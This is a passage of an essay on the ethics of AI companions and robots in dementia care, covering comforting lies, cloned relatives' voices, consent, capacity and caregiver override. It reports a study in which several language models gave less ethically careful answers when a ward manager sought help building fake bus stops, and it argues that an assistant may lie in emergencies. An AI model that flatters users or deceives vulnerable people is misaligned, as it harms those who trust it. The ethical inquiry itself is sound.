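In *Robot lies in health care*, Matthias (2015) argues that robots may sometimes deceive their users, and that deception can even be "morally indicated". Matthias considers how deception affects trust and the user's autonomy, and arrives at four conditions. As Cox and colleagues summarise them, a robot's lie must serve the patient's best interests, increase her autonomy, lead to no harm and be transparent.

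When the widow is frantic and nothing else has calmed her, telling her that her husband is working late probably serves her interests. On most evenings she asks about him calmly, and a conversation about him would serve her just as well.

The lie is harder to defend on grounds of autonomy. Panic can leave a person unable to choose anything, so one could argue that calming her lets her choose how to spend her evening, but she will then plan it around a man who is not coming. If she stays home to wait for him when she would have enjoyed supper at her daughter's, the lie has taken away a choice she could have made well. Lying is also an odd kind of soft paternalism, because it keeps her uninformed.

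Whether a lie harms a person with dementia depends on what she does next. If an assistant tells her that someone is driving over to see her, she may forget it within ten minutes, or she may stand at an open door in January looking for the car. Nobody can be certain that a lie will do no harm, and repeating it every night makes harm more likely.

Transparency looks impossible here, because a lie that the widow can see through will not comfort her. The condition makes more sense for Matthias's main concern, users who overestimate what a machine can do. Someone can still enjoy a robot's company after learning how it works, but hearing that her husband is on his way will not comfort the widow if she knows he is dead. Telling her daughter about the lie makes it transparent only to the daughter. The nearest substitute is the widow's own permission, given while she could still think the matter through,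 though people disagree about how much that permission should count years later.

So the nightly lie fails the transparency condition, probably fails the autonomy condition, and meets the other two only on some evenings. Asking what her husband was like easily meets all four.

### Last resort, or never?

Those four conditions, as summarised, do not require anyone to try an honest answer first, though people who regard deception as a last resort do. Dreiman's *Older Adults, Carebots, and Deceit* (2021) discusses a very similar case, in which Sam, who is 85 and has dementia, asks his AI assistant when his long-dead mother is coming to visit. Dreiman thinks a lie could be justified, because the truth is known to distress Sam and little in his care depends on the answer, but only after the assistant has tried to avoid the question or change the subject.

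Sally, also 85, has a perfect memory and asks the same question as a joke. Dreiman would never allow a lie to her. Dreiman also wouldn't allow a lie to a confused patient about an operation, because too much depends on it. Dreiman would allow only lies about minor matters to people with poor cognition, and calls even those "rarely warranted".

This rule is sensible, but following it requires knowing which matters are small. The widow's question sounds small until she unlocks the door. Age doesn't help the assistant here, since Sam and Sally are the same age.

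Rosalind Abdool takes a similar position in a thesis on deceiving patients, allowing deception only in rare cases where no alternative offers a better balance of benefit to harm. Abdool treats a significant risk of distrust as a reason against it. The medical advisory service of Germany's health insurers applies comparable conditions to "fictional worlds" in care homes, such as a fake bus stop where residents who want to leave can sit and wait. Kolb (2026) lists these conditions in *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear*: the fiction must help a particular person in a particular situation, there must be no suitable alternative, and relieving staff must not be its main purpose. The service also rejects standardised fictions, which counts against programming an assistant to give every widow the same reply.

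On a stricter view, lying to the widow violates her dignity even when it works. Murray and colleagues cite Tom Kitwood, the psychologist who made personhood central to thinking about dementia care, and who counted lying as part of a "malignant social psychology". Other opponents call therapeutic untruths a betrayal of trust or a form of abuse. On this view, someone who lies to the widow is managing her when he should be talking with her, and this wrongs her whether or not she finds out. In the case of the bread that never came, the patient asked for something ordinary and was tricked, and the trick seemed to work because the patient forgot about it.

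Murray and colleagues reply that people's stories are part of who they are, so a carer may have to go along with a patient's version to preserve the patient's dignity. One patient had spent years as a ship's captain and chief engineer, and staff planned to call him "Boss", as his crews had. That does seem respectful, but it honours something true about his past, and telling the widow that her husband is in traffic does not.

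The two views conflict less often than they seem to. Someone who thinks lying always violates dignity can also use validation instead of announcing the husband's death every evening. The views differ when gentler replies have failed and silence is dangerous. Suppose the widow is putting on her coat at eleven at night to meet her husband's train, it is snowing, and neither her daughter nor a neighbour has answered yet. If the only way to keep her indoors until someone comes is to say that he has rung and wants her to wait, an assistant should say it, as a nurse rightly would.

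Another evening she may ask whether her husband is dead. In that case she suspects that he is and wants to know for certain, which a lie would prevent. She should hear the truth, preferably from someone who can sit with her.

### What changes when the speaker is a machine

Almost everything known about therapeutic lies concerns human carers, and several differences matter when an assistant takes their place.

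The best argument for letting an assistant lie is consistency. Staff on different shifts tell different stories, so a widow who asks where her husband is may be told in the morning that he is at the cottage and in the evening that he is at work. Staff also get tired, and patients notice. Software could keep to one story and tell it in the same kind tone the fiftieth time she asks. But the same patience removes much of the excuse for lying. People often lie to her because they are busy or worn out and a lie ends the conversation. An assistant doesn't get busy or tired, so it can ask her about her husband for as long as she wants to talk.

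Scale is a reason for an assistant not to lie, because a nurse who misjudges a lie hurts one patient and may see the harm, while a company repeats the mistake in every home that uses its product. Central control would make the lies easier to inspect and correct, but someone would still have to inspect them. Cox and colleagues suggest that such control may call for stricter oversight.

The assistant also lacks the relationship that makes a lie forgivable. Participants in Casey and colleagues' focus groups accepted a good lie from a carer who knew the person. An assistant may store details about a woman with dementia, such as her husband's name and favourite hymn, but it has not earned her trust over years as a daughter has. *Alzheimer's disease*, an essay on ethics and the medical humanities, adds that even people with advanced dementia often still sense whether a speaker is authentic.

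Most assistants cannot see the person's face. A carer who tells her a lie can see her frown and change course, while a voice assistant on the telephone has only her words and tone. A camera would help a little. The harder problem, which Cox and colleagues raise, is judging whether this person, on this evening, would find the truth unbearable or would want to hear it. Human carers get this wrong too, but they can usually see the consequences sooner.

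Commercial ownership is another reason for an assistant not to lie. The company may want the person with dementia to keep talking, and the relative who pays may want her to stop ringing. In either case the lie serves someone else, and lies told for that reason tended to fail on the English wards. The assistant is also unlikely to resist a customer who has already decided to deceive. Kolb asked four language models about fake bus stops, wording the request in five ways, and had another copy of one of the models score each answer out of seven for ethical care. Answers to an open question about bus stops averaged 5.9. The average fell to 2.3 when the request was worded as coming from an experienced ward manager who said that the team was in favour and asked for help setting one up.

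| Model | Open question | Nurse asks whether to introduce one | Ward manager asks for help setting one up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| Mistral Large | 6.0 | 5.4 | 0.2 |

Kolb blames sycophancy, the tendency of language models to say what the user seems to want to hear. The scores only partly support this. A nurse who had heard good things about bus stops and wanted a recommendation still got a careful answer. Scores dropped with the ward manager, who also asked for instructions rather than a recommendation, and instructions naturally contain fewer ethical caveats. Each cell had only five answers, and newer models may behave differently. But the drop is still a practical concern, because relatives setting up an assistant will mostly ask for instructions. A son who tells it to say that Dad is at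 work may never hear that there are other ways to answer.

Because of these differences, designers should set stricter rules on lying for an assistant than a good care home sets for its nurses. The assistant should by default validate the person's feelings and redirect the conversation. It should lie only in an emergency, never as a planned, routine reply.

### How people judge a robot's white lie

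The public seems more lenient. In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, 498 adults recruited online each read one of three stories about a deceptive robot. In one story, the robot told a patient with Alzheimer's disease that her dead husband was coming home, according to George Mason University's *George Mason PhD student looks at deception and human-robot interactions* (2025).

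| What the robot did | Approval (−100 to 100) | Deceptiveness (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Lied to a patient about her dead husband | 22.7 | 62.4 |
| Acted as if lifting a heavy object hurt | −39.3 | 60.4 |
| Secretly recorded people while cleaning | −74.6 | 78.3 |

On average, people approved of the lie about the husband even though they saw it as deceptive. Of the roughly 170 who read that story, 64 justified the lie as preventing harm and 34 as sparing the patient's feelings, while ten said nothing could justify it. Approval varied widely (standard deviation 59 points), so many readers must have disapproved.

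The result supports lying less strongly than it seems to. The participants were 37 years old on average and were judging a lie told to someone else. Berridge and colleagues' respondents, who were imagining having dementia themselves, mostly disliked the idea of being allowed to believe that an artificial companion was human. That is a different deception, but people may well approve more readily of comforting lies for others than for themselves. The story also described a single lie, and the researchers did not ask whether the robot should have changed the subject instead.

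Views may also differ between cultures, particularly where a strong sense of duty to parents shapes care. In *Following Their Realities*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked caregivers in a Confucian country about robot deception in dementia care. The phrase in the title resembles what English-speaking staff call going along with a belief. Caregivers' opinions are useful evidence about what families will accept, but they cannot replace the opinions of the people who would be deceived.

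### Borrowing a relative's voice

A cloned voice can deceive someone even if everything it says is true. KindredMind, an app sold in Canada and the United States, answers phone calls from a person with dementia in a clone of their caregiver's voice. Prices start at 179 Canadian dollars a month, according to KindredMind's *AI Voice Companion for Dementia Families*. In UsAgainstAlzheimer's' *The Calls You Can't Answer* (2026), its co-founder, Kirstin Thomas, describes leaving a theatre while her daughter was dancing on stage to take a call from her mother, who has dementia. She says other families receive up to a hundred calls a day.

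The interviewer asked Thomas almost exactly the widow's question. Thomas said that when a caller asks for someone who has died, the app neither corrects them nor makes up an elaborate lie. It might ask for a fond memory, then gently move to something more pleasant. This is validation followed by redirection, and it is a good answer, but the caller believes her daughter is giving it.

Thomas does not tell her mother that the voice is AI, because her mother could not understand or remember the explanation. She says the app covers calls she cannot take, and that she still visits almost every day. Her account of the strain is convincing, but her mother's forgetting shows only that disclosure would be difficult, not that the deception is harmless. If the cloned voice says that Thomas is coming on Sunday when she isn't, her mother will feel let down by Thomas over a promise she never made. If her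 mother gets used to trusting that voice on the telephone, she also loses one of her few ways of telling family from fraudsters.

The evidence that a familiar voice reduces agitation is much more limited than Thomas suggests in saying that many trials have shown it. Simulated presence therapy, which KindredMind builds on, means playing a person with dementia a relative's recording, usually of happy shared memories. In the first study, in 1995, Woods and Ashley played such tapes to 27 nursing-home residents and reported much less problem behaviour, though in 7% of their observations it stayed the same or got worse.

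*Simulated presence therapy for dementia*, a Cochrane review that searched for trials up to April 2020, found only three that qualified, with 144 participants in total. Even within one trial, the results depended on how agitation was measured. Direct observation and a weekly staff survey showed no reduction, but the staff's own logs showed one. Two trials also tested personalised music, and neither found a significant difference between it and a recording of a relative's voice. The reviewers rated the evidence as very low in quality and drew no conclusion about whether the therapy works. They also noted that some recordings could upset the listener.

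A later review, *Supportive Interventions Involving Family Carers of Patients With Delirium Superimposed on Dementia*, describes a hospital trial with somewhat better results. Agitated patients with delirium, a sudden state of confusion, watched a one-minute video message from a relative or a one-minute nature video, or received usual care. Of the 111 who completed the trial, 67 had dementia. The family message reduced agitation by a small but statistically significant amount, and the nature video worked better than usual care. But the relatives had recorded these messages themselves. An assistant using a cloned voice composes new sentences and answers questions, so trials of recordings don't establish its benefits or risks.

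An assistant can imitate a relative's voice without hiding that it is an AI. In South Korea, the advertising agency Daehong and Bobath Memorial Hospital have developed A.I.ways Call, which recreates relatives' voices for people with early-stage dementia and tells them that they are talking to an AI service. According to Campaign Asia's *AI answers family calls for dementia patients in South Korea*, a university pilot recorded 70% fewer expressions of anxiety. The article mentions no control group or number of participants, so the figure proves little, but it does suggest that people in the early stages can find comfort in a familiar voice after being told that it is an AI.

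The most troubling version would be an assistant that answered the widow in her husband's voice. She can doubt a claim that he is working late, but if she thinks she has just spoken to him, she has every reason to believe he is alive and to disbelieve her daughter, who knows he is dead. China drafted a ban on imitating older users' relatives and then dropped it, so families and companies there may have to decide for themselves whether to do this. A real recording of him, presented to her as a recording, would let her hear his voice without deceiving her.

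KindredMind's co-founder already offers an alternative for the daughter's calls. Families can choose a voice that introduces itself as an assistant, explains that the daughter is in a meeting and says when she will ring back. Thomas recommends it for people with mild cognitive impairment. It might also comfort many people with dementia. A trial that assigned callers to one voice or the other would show whether the cloned voice calms them any better.

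## Who can consent when memory and judgement decline?

The widow who now asks every evening for her dead husband could have told her family, while she was well, whether she would accept comforting lies, a cloned voice or a robot in her room. Few people think to do this, and those who do may feel differently later. Somebody then has to work out which decisions she can still make, though most older people never need this kind of help.

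Capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. For this reason, Largent, Morain and Karlawish (2026) write in *Designing Consent Processes for Research With Older Adults* that "one should never end a sentence with capacity". Anyone who says that a woman lacks capacity has to say which decision she is unable to make. The rule is for American researchers, but it would also help a son who tells the person installing a robot that his mother "can't consent".

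### Four abilities

Clinicians usually look for four abilities, which Paul Appelbaum and Thomas Grisso drew from American court cases. *Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment* (Appelbaum, 2007) suggests questions for testing each one.

Understanding means grasping the main facts, so the doctor asks the patient to explain the illness, the treatment and the alternatives in her own words. Appreciating means accepting that those facts apply to oneself. In Largent and colleagues' example of a drug trial, a person who compares randomisation to flipping a coin understands it, while a person who says "I could receive the placebo" appreciates it. Reasoning means comparing the options and giving reasons for preferring one. Expressing a choice means stating a preference, in speech or some other way, and keeping to it. Someone whose illness makes her reverse her answer every few minutes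 may lack capacity for that reason alone.

The test concerns how a person decides, so someone can pass it and still make a choice that others think foolish. Appelbaum describes a 75-year-old woman with a gangrenous foot who refuses an amputation because she says she has lived long enough and wants to die with her body intact. Her doctor has noticed growing confusion over the past year, and she now seems depressed, but neither fact proves that she is unable to decide. She may refuse the operation if she can explain that she will probably die without it and why she prefers that.

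Because her life is at stake, Appelbaum would expect her to do relatively well on all four abilities. This is the "sliding scale": the riskier the choice, the better the patient must perform. Critics object that a patient could then be competent to accept an operation but not to refuse it, which makes it easy for doctors to override refusals. With an assistant, agreeing is often the riskier choice, so a woman who agrees to share everything she says would have to perform better than one who declines.

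Doctors apply the test unevenly. In one study, five doctors watched recorded interviews and agreed about who was competent hardly more often than chance (a kappa of 0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement). Giving doctors explicit legal criteria raised the figure to 0.46. Among 302 patients in hospital with acute illnesses, as many as 48% could not consent to treatment, but the staff looking after them had noticed only about a quarter of those. The best-known structured interview takes about 20 minutes and produces more consistent scores, according to Appelbaum, who receives fees from its sales.

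Of the abilities that assessors test, expressing a choice is the weakest evidence that a person can consent. In *Anxiety Impacts Consent Capacity to Treatment in Alzheimer's Disease*, most participants could say which treatment they wanted, but they scored less than half marks on understanding the alternatives, risks and benefits, and on comparing them. A companion AI that asks "Is that all right?" and records a yes has tested only whether the person can express a choice, which is the ability people with Alzheimer's disease are most likely to keep.

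### The right to be unwise

England's *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which also covers Wales, begins with five principles:

1. Everyone must assume that a person has capacity until somebody establishes that she lacks it.
2. Nobody may treat her as unable to decide until they have taken all practicable steps to help her.
3. An unwise decision does not by itself show that she is unable to decide.
4. Anyone who acts or decides for a person who lacks capacity must do so in her best interests.
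5. Before acting, they must consider whether something less restrictive would work as well.

Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, even a temporary one, leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate her decision. Age, appearance or behaviour alone cannot establish incapacity. She needs to retain the information only briefly, so a person with memory loss can still make a valid decision at lunch even if he will have forgotten the conversation by supper.

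The drafters of the Mental Capacity Act 2005 deliberately left out the word "appreciation", but judges still need the idea. *Applying decision-making capacity criteria in practice* sorted the reasons English courts gave for their findings. The largest group concerned whether the person could apply the information to herself. Friends and relatives can assess capacity for everyday matters, according to *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a guide from the mental health charity Mind. Harder decisions may need a doctor or another professional.

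The third principle protects a man who tells a chatbot about his debts and his marriage, knows the company keeps everything he says, and carries on because he likes talking to the chatbot. His children may think this reckless. If he has always been secretive, the change in his behaviour would be a fair reason to ask him a few questions, but if he answers them well, no further inquiry is needed.

### Supported decision-making

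Under the English Act, if someone cannot make a decision even with help, somebody else makes it for them. By contrast, Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the United Kingdom has ratified, gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others. Legal capacity is the standing to have one's decisions recognised in law, and it differs from the mental abilities that a clinician tests. Governments must provide the support people need to use it. Helping a person reach and express her own decision, instead of deciding for her, is called supported decision-making.

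In General Comment No. 1 (2014), the United Nations committee that monitors the convention regards guardianship and similar arrangements as discriminatory. It also rejects poor performance on a mental test as grounds for removing someone's legal capacity. If serious efforts fail to establish what a person wants, the committee says others should follow the best interpretation of her will and preferences rather than her best interests. It has kept to this position since. A compilation by the International Disability Alliance (2025) includes the committee's complaint that families in Kiribati decide for disabled relatives because support is lacking.

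The best argument for this approach is that some apparent incapacity comes from poor explanation. Largent and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which a memory and organisational aid improved the ability of people with mild Alzheimer's disease to consent to research. A test without the aid would have underestimated their ability. Critics point to people who cannot express a preference at all, or whose stated preference may really be a domineering relative's. Someone has to interpret what such a person wants, and an interpreter with no evidence of her wishes is deciding for her, even if the law treats the decision as hers.

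In ordinary cases the two approaches require much the same work, since the English Act also requires helping a person to decide before concluding that she can't. If that help fails, an English decision-maker asks what would be best for the woman, taking her wishes into account, whereas the committee would have the helper keep trying to work out what she would want.

Whoever helps an older adult decide whether to consent should be independent of the product. A companion AI may explain its own recording patiently and in simple words, but its maker benefits if the user agrees. A friend with no stake in the decision is a better helper, and a social worker might be too.

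English law has recently given more weight to what people express without full capacity. In June 2026 the UK Supreme Court held in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026) that people who cannot make their own decisions about where they live may still give or withhold "valid consent" to confinement if they know enough about their situation to show whether they are happy with it. The judgment concerns the right to liberty and does not govern robots or data. It can also reduce protection, because someone who validly consents is no longer deprived of liberty in law and loses the safeguards that go with that status. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West* reproduces the court's warning that "where there is serious doubt, no inference of valid consent should be drawn".

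### A seal, a recording and a daughter

Suppose an 81-year-old retired auditor has mild to moderate dementia. Her family offers her a robot seal, a talking companion that records conversations so it can refer back to them, and a service that sends her health data to her daughter. Each of these three decisions requires her to understand different things.

| | Keeping the seal | Letting the companion record | Sending health data to her daughter |
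|---|---|---|---|
| Main facts | It is a machine that moves and makes noises | It keeps her words after they stop talking, and company staff may hear them | What it sends, how often and who else can see it |
| What they mean for her | It will sit in her room | Tonight's complaint about her son will be on record | Her daughter will learn about her falls and bad days |
| What to weigh | Whether she likes it | Better reminders against less privacy | Quicker help against pressure to stop living alone |
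| Undoing it | Give it back | Stop recording, and ask the company to delete the rest | Stop sending, though her daughter will remember what she saw |

If a woman with declining memory strokes a robotic seal, calls it a daft toy and says somebody can take it away if it gets on her nerves, she understands enough to consent to having it. A 20-minute interview about it would be absurd.

She finds recording harder to understand. At first she thinks the companion forgets everything when it falls silent, so she is startled when a friend plays back something she said to it the day before. She then says she would like it to remember her appointments but not to record when her sister visits. She has understood that it keeps recordings, applied that fact to her own life and set a sensible condition. She could make this decision only with help, which Largent and colleagues call "marginal capacity".

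An older woman immediately agrees to share her health data with her daughter, because her daughter is a good girl. When a friend asks what her daughter will see, she answers that the data will prove there is nothing wrong with her. She fell twice last month but does not believe it. The friend tries again on another morning, with a drawing and without the daughter in the room, and gets the same answer. The woman can express a choice and may understand broadly what the service does, but she does not appreciate what it will reveal about her, so she currently lacks the capacity to consent to sharing that data.

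Her friend can still ask her a simpler question. "Should it ring your daughter if you fall and can't get up?" is much easier to answer than whether to send months of sleep and movement data, and she may answer it well. She may also be able to say whom she trusts to decide the rest. Largent and colleagues note that choosing a representative often takes less ability than making the decision the representative will face.

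If she had refused the service while accepting that she falls and knowing that she might lie on the floor for hours, her decision would have been unwise but hers to make. Families tend to question a parent's capacity when the parent refuses. Her ready agreement deserved just as much scrutiny, but a company using a consent form would have accepted it without question.

### Asking again

The English Act lets her decide about the recording even if she forgets the conversation by evening. But the companion will go on recording for months, and her understanding on one afternoon is a weak justification for that. Consent to an assistant has to last as long as the assistant is in use, so somebody has to keep checking that the person still consents.

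For long studies in which researchers expect participants to decline, Largent and colleagues advise reassessing capacity when something changes rather than on a fixed schedule. Researchers should watch how participants manage and whether they still seem willing, and should reassess, for instance, someone who starts having trouble completing the procedures. For an AI companion, this would mean reassessing capacity when the user seems surprised that it remembers something or asks who told it.

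The companion can also ask, "I'd like to remember what you tell me about your sister. Is that all right?" This takes a few seconds and comes when the answer means something to her. But a machine can keep asking indefinitely, and if it asks every hour until she agrees, it has worn her down. A refusal should therefore hold until something relevant changes, and a permission should lapse unless she renews it, although software makers usually prefer the reverse.

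When a person can no longer consent, she may still assent or dissent. In research, assent is a positive agreement from someone who understands at least a little of what is going on and can communicate a choice. It does not replace legal consent, which a representative must still give. Dissent is an objection, in words or otherwise, and it requires no reason and usually no understanding. Largent and colleagues would nearly always honour a sustained objection, even if the representative has agreed. If a person's response stays ambiguous, researchers should normally leave her out of the study.

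Their main exception is research that offers a direct benefit available nowhere else. Companion robots rarely qualify, because the evidence that they relieve loneliness or depression is weak and other kinds of company exist. If a resident keeps pushing a robot seal away, her refusal should therefore be respected.

It is hard to tell whether someone is dissenting. Largent and colleagues give the example of a participant who walks out of an examination room, who may be objecting or may be agitated for some other reason. Similarly, a woman who pushes a robotic seal off her lap may dislike it, or she may want her lunch. Someone who knows her can often tell the difference. Staff can offer the seal again another day, but they must not coax her until she gives in.

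A machine may be worse than staff at noticing when a person with dementia objects to it. Wangmo, Lipps and colleagues (2019), in *Ethical concerns with the use of intelligent assistive technology*, interviewed 20 clinicians and researchers in Switzerland, Germany and Italy. One said that a person with dementia can still decide in the moment that she dislikes a robot, and that others must respect this, but asked what happens "if the robot doesn't notice it". Several suggested watching for agitation or discomfort and treating it as grounds to revoke earlier consent. An AI companion can at least stop when its user says "stop", "go away" or "leave me alone", without asking her to confirm in a settings menu.

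### Choices recorded early

Most of the people whom Wangmo and colleagues interviewed also favoured advance directives for technology, in which people record their choices while they can still make them. Let's Talk Tech, a web application from the University of Washington, attempts to put this into practice. A person with mild dementia and a care partner, usually a spouse, work through it together without a professional. It covers location tracking, sensors in the home, web cameras and companion robots. For each, it explains what the technology does and its main benefits and risks, prompts the pair to talk, and records whether the person with dementia would want it, refuse it or accept it on conditions. It also offers alternatives that don't involve such technology, so that refusing is a real option. The pair can return to the summary of these choices and change it.

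In *Advance Planning for Technology Use in Dementia Care*, Berridge, Turner and colleagues (2022) tried advance planning for technology use with people who had mild Alzheimer's disease. Of the 110 people invited, 33 enrolled with a partner, and 29 pairs completed every module, nearly all in one sitting. About half the pairs found the conversation uncomfortable because it made them think about decline or becoming a burden, but all of them said it was worth it. One partner explained that afterwards "we're not guessing".

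The pilot also showed how short the period is in which people with Alzheimer's disease can both follow the questions and see why they matter. Eleven care partners had turned down the invitation because the disease was already too advanced. Two who took part thought their spouses had passed the early stage, and those spouses struggled to follow the questions. Other people with the disease were so mildly affected that they could not see why they would ever need such devices. On average four days later, up to six of the 29 people with Alzheimer's disease could not remember the tool well enough to rate it. Presumably some had also forgotten the choices they had recorded.

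Care partners gained more than the people whose choices the planning tool records. In *Pilot Study of a Self-Administered Advance Planning Tool for Technology Use* (Berridge, Turner and Liu, 2022), both groups rated their own understanding higher afterwards, but partners improved more on several measures and felt better prepared to decide. *Let's Talk Tech* (Berridge, 2024) reports that partners came to understand every technology better, while people with Alzheimer's disease improved their understanding of only two kinds. The pilot compared participants before and after they used the tool and had no control group. Veeva's register lists a randomised trial with 240 participants, in which half the pairs use the tool and half receive usual care. The trial's results have not yet been published.

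A summary helps only if the right people see it. In *Sharing Patient Technology Preferences With Dementia Care Networks* (Berridge, Turner and colleagues, 2025), 15 more pairs used the tool. Ten of the care partners wanted to share the summary with other relatives, and about half wanted clinicians to have it. Of 32 clinicians who looked at a sample, 30 said they would want such reports for their patients. But none of these studies ran long enough to show whether families kept to the choices years later.

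Choices about companion robots may hold up least well as the technology changes. Some pairs in the 2022 pilot were unsure what such a robot could do, even after using the tool. Someone who accepted one then had not agreed to a language model that remembers every conversation or imitates her daughter's voice. Recording the reasons along with the choice would be safer, because a reason such as "I don't mind a machine, but nobody is to listen in" will still make sense after the product has changed.

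### Should earlier wishes win?

Suppose the auditor wrote in such a record that she wanted no machine that pretended to be alive. She had spent her career catching people who falsified accounts, and she told everyone she would rather be miserable than made a fool of. Three years later, her dementia is much worse, and the robotic seal she once called a daft toy is her main pleasure. She sings to it, sleeps beside it and believes it is a living animal.

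In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin gives the classic argument for following a person's earlier wishes. He separates experiential interests, which concern how life feels, from critical interests, which concern what a person thinks makes her life a good one. A person with advanced dementia can still enjoy herself, but Dworkin argues that she can no longer form a view of her life as a whole, so the critical interests that count are the ones she formed while competent. On his view, the wishes she formed then have authority over how others treat her later, a principle called precedent autonomy. Dworkin applied it to Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described as remarkably happy. If Margo had earlier signed a refusal of life-saving treatment, Dworkin would have respected it despite her happiness.

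On Dworkin's view, the seal should be taken away. The auditor cared about seeing things as they are, and she wanted to prevent the kind of mistaken pleasure she now takes in it. A defender of Dworkin could soften this conclusion by arguing that the deception is trivial compared with the frauds she had in mind, but that is harder to argue when she put her wish explicitly in writing. Following that wish, however, would mean taking the seal from a woman who will cry for it and cannot understand why it is gone.

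In her 1995 reply to Dworkin, Rebecca Dresser starts from the person who has to live with the result. She argues that many people never shape their lives around a grand plan. Those who write instructions about dementia often know little about what it will be like, and unlike other people who make plans, they lose the ability to reconsider. Dresser would therefore protect the woman's current interests and let her keep the seal unless it harmed her, for instance if she lay awake worrying that it had not eaten.

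This answer is kind, but it makes the auditor's record nearly worthless whenever she seems content. It would also permit almost any pleasant deception that never upset her, including a husband's cloned voice. People also have less reason to have an uncomfortable conversation and write down their instructions if they expect others to ignore them.

Agnieszka Jaworska, in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), questions Dworkin's belief that people with dementia have lost their critical interests. Jaworska argues that valuing something means thinking it worth wanting and feeling that one would be mistaken not to care about it. A person can do this without a good memory or a grasp of their whole life story. Jaworska gives the example of Dr B, a man with Alzheimer's disease who took pride in helping with a research project and dismissed the games at his day centre as "filler". Dr B still had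 values of his own, although he needed other people to arrange things for him.

Under Jaworska's approach, the family would watch the auditor for signs of what she still values. If she asks whether the seal is real and is annoyed when a nurse winks at a colleague, she still values not being fooled, and they should tell her the truth. She may still keep the seal as a toy. If she never asks but takes pride in keeping the seal warm and clean, she may value looking after something. Her family could then rely less on the illusion by giving her something else to care for, perhaps a visiting dog or some tomato plants. If she shows no sign of valuing anything and only relaxes when she holds the fur, Jaworska's argument no longer applies, and Dresser's concern for how she feels now is the best remaining guide.

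Relatives can easily misread these signs. A daughter may see contentment because she wants peace, or hear a protest in every question because she remembers her mother's principles. *Emotion and Value in the Evaluation of Medical Decision-Making Capacity* reviews a related question that courts and clinicians have begun to consider, which is how far emotion and value belong in capacity tests. But tests of the four abilities do not measure whether a person still cares about anything.

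For the seal, Jaworska's view gives the best answer, because the auditor's response to it is visible every day. Her earlier wishes should count for more where she has no present response. For example, she may once have written that no company may keep recordings of her. If she does not know that a recording exists, her contentment is no evidence that she accepts it, and her written statement is the only guide to her wishes. The English Act leaves room for this approach. It requires decision-makers to consider past and present wishes and feelings, "in particular" any relevant statement the person wrote while they had capacity, but it does not rank them.

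### Should an assistant judge capacity from conversation?

A companion AI that talks to someone every day can detect when she loses words, repeats herself or mixes up dates. ElliQ sends alerts to clinicians, and it would be a small further step for software to decide that she can no longer consent.

Daily contact has advantages. Hospital staff overlooked most of the patients who could not consent, and a companion can compare today's conversation with months of earlier ones. A change within a day may mean delirium from an infection, which needs a doctor quickly.

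Inferring a lasting loss of capacity is much harder. In ADReSS, a 2020 research competition, the best entry correctly sorted 43 of 48 people into those with and without Alzheimer's disease, using recordings of them describing a picture. Half the speakers had the disease, a much higher share than among ordinary users. Of 1,000 people aged 65 and over, about 100 have dementia. Software that correctly classified 90% of those with dementia and 90% of those without would flag about 90 people who have it and 90 who do not, so half its alarms would be false.

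Even a person correctly flagged as having dementia may still be able to consent. Appelbaum reports that more than half of people with mild to moderate dementia may have impaired capacity to consent to treatment or research, but many can still consent. If half of the 90 correctly flagged users could still make the decision in question, and so could the 90 flagged users without dementia, only one in four flagged users would lack capacity. Many other things can also make a user's speech resemble that of someone in decline, such as speaking a second language, a stroke that affected speech or badly fitting dentures.

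Timing causes further errors. People with dementia are often worse in the late afternoon, and lonely people may well talk to their AI companions most in the evening. Appelbaum advises assessing a patient at least twice, at different times, where possible, before concluding that she is incompetent. He also advises treating anything that might be clouding her mind, such as fever or sedation, and seeing whether she improves, which software cannot do from a transcript.

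If a companion wrongly tells a family that their mother seems to lack capacity, they may start talking over her, and a correction a month later will not fully undo the harm. She may have been chatting about her garden and not known that she was being assessed. Clinicians should generally tell a patient why they are assessing her, though they do not need her consent. A companion that assesses people in secret does not meet even that standard. Users who suspect they are being assessed may hide their lapses, or stop talking to the companion on the days when they most need company.

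An assistant can check whether users understand a decision without diagnosing them. Before it starts sending data to a user's daughter, it can explain what it will send and ask, "Can you tell me in your own words what she'll be able to see?" This question is borrowed from Appelbaum and concerns only the decision at hand. The assistant should ask everyone, whatever their age, so that the question doesn't insult anyone, and a user with a good memory can answer in seconds. If the answer is muddled, the assistant can try simpler words, suggest talking again another morning or offer to bring in someone the user trusts, and send nothing in the meantime. A muddled answer does not justify ignoring the user's request to stop recording.

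## When may a caregiver overrule the user or see what they said?

Caregiver override is a caregiver's power to set, block, approve or see what the assistant does for the user. For example, an older woman's son may hold the password to her assistant even though she is capable of deciding what it does. If she agreed to this and can end it, he is only doing something she asked of him. If she never agreed, it is usually paternalism, and it is hard paternalism when it overrules a choice she made knowingly and freely.

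### Five forms of override

| Form | Example | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | A daughter enters a daily walk in a caregiver app | Some say over what the assistant urges her to do |
| Locking functions | Software keeps the front door shut when she tries to leave | The ability to act at all |
| Approving actions | An app will not move a reminder until a relative confirms | The ability to act alone |
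| Reading conversations | A son scrolls through what she told a chatbot | Privacy in what she says |
| Receiving alerts | A robot messages the family when her sleep changes | Control over who knows, and when |

One product can combine several of these, as ElliQ's caregiver app does with goals and alerts. Samantha Reig, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, studies how families react to more drastic software that can disable a car or stove or keep an exit locked.

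A user will discover a locked stove when she tries to cook, and can complain about it, but she may never discover that someone is reading her conversations. Reading them is also the hardest form of intervention to justify, because relatives rarely need the conversations in order to help. For example, a daughter needs to know that her mother has fallen, but not that her mother called her selfish.

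### Paying, worrying and having legal authority

A son who pays for the assistant or worries about his mother has good reason to want information, but that doesn't give him the right to decide for her. In England and Wales, even next of kin have no general power to make decisions for another adult.

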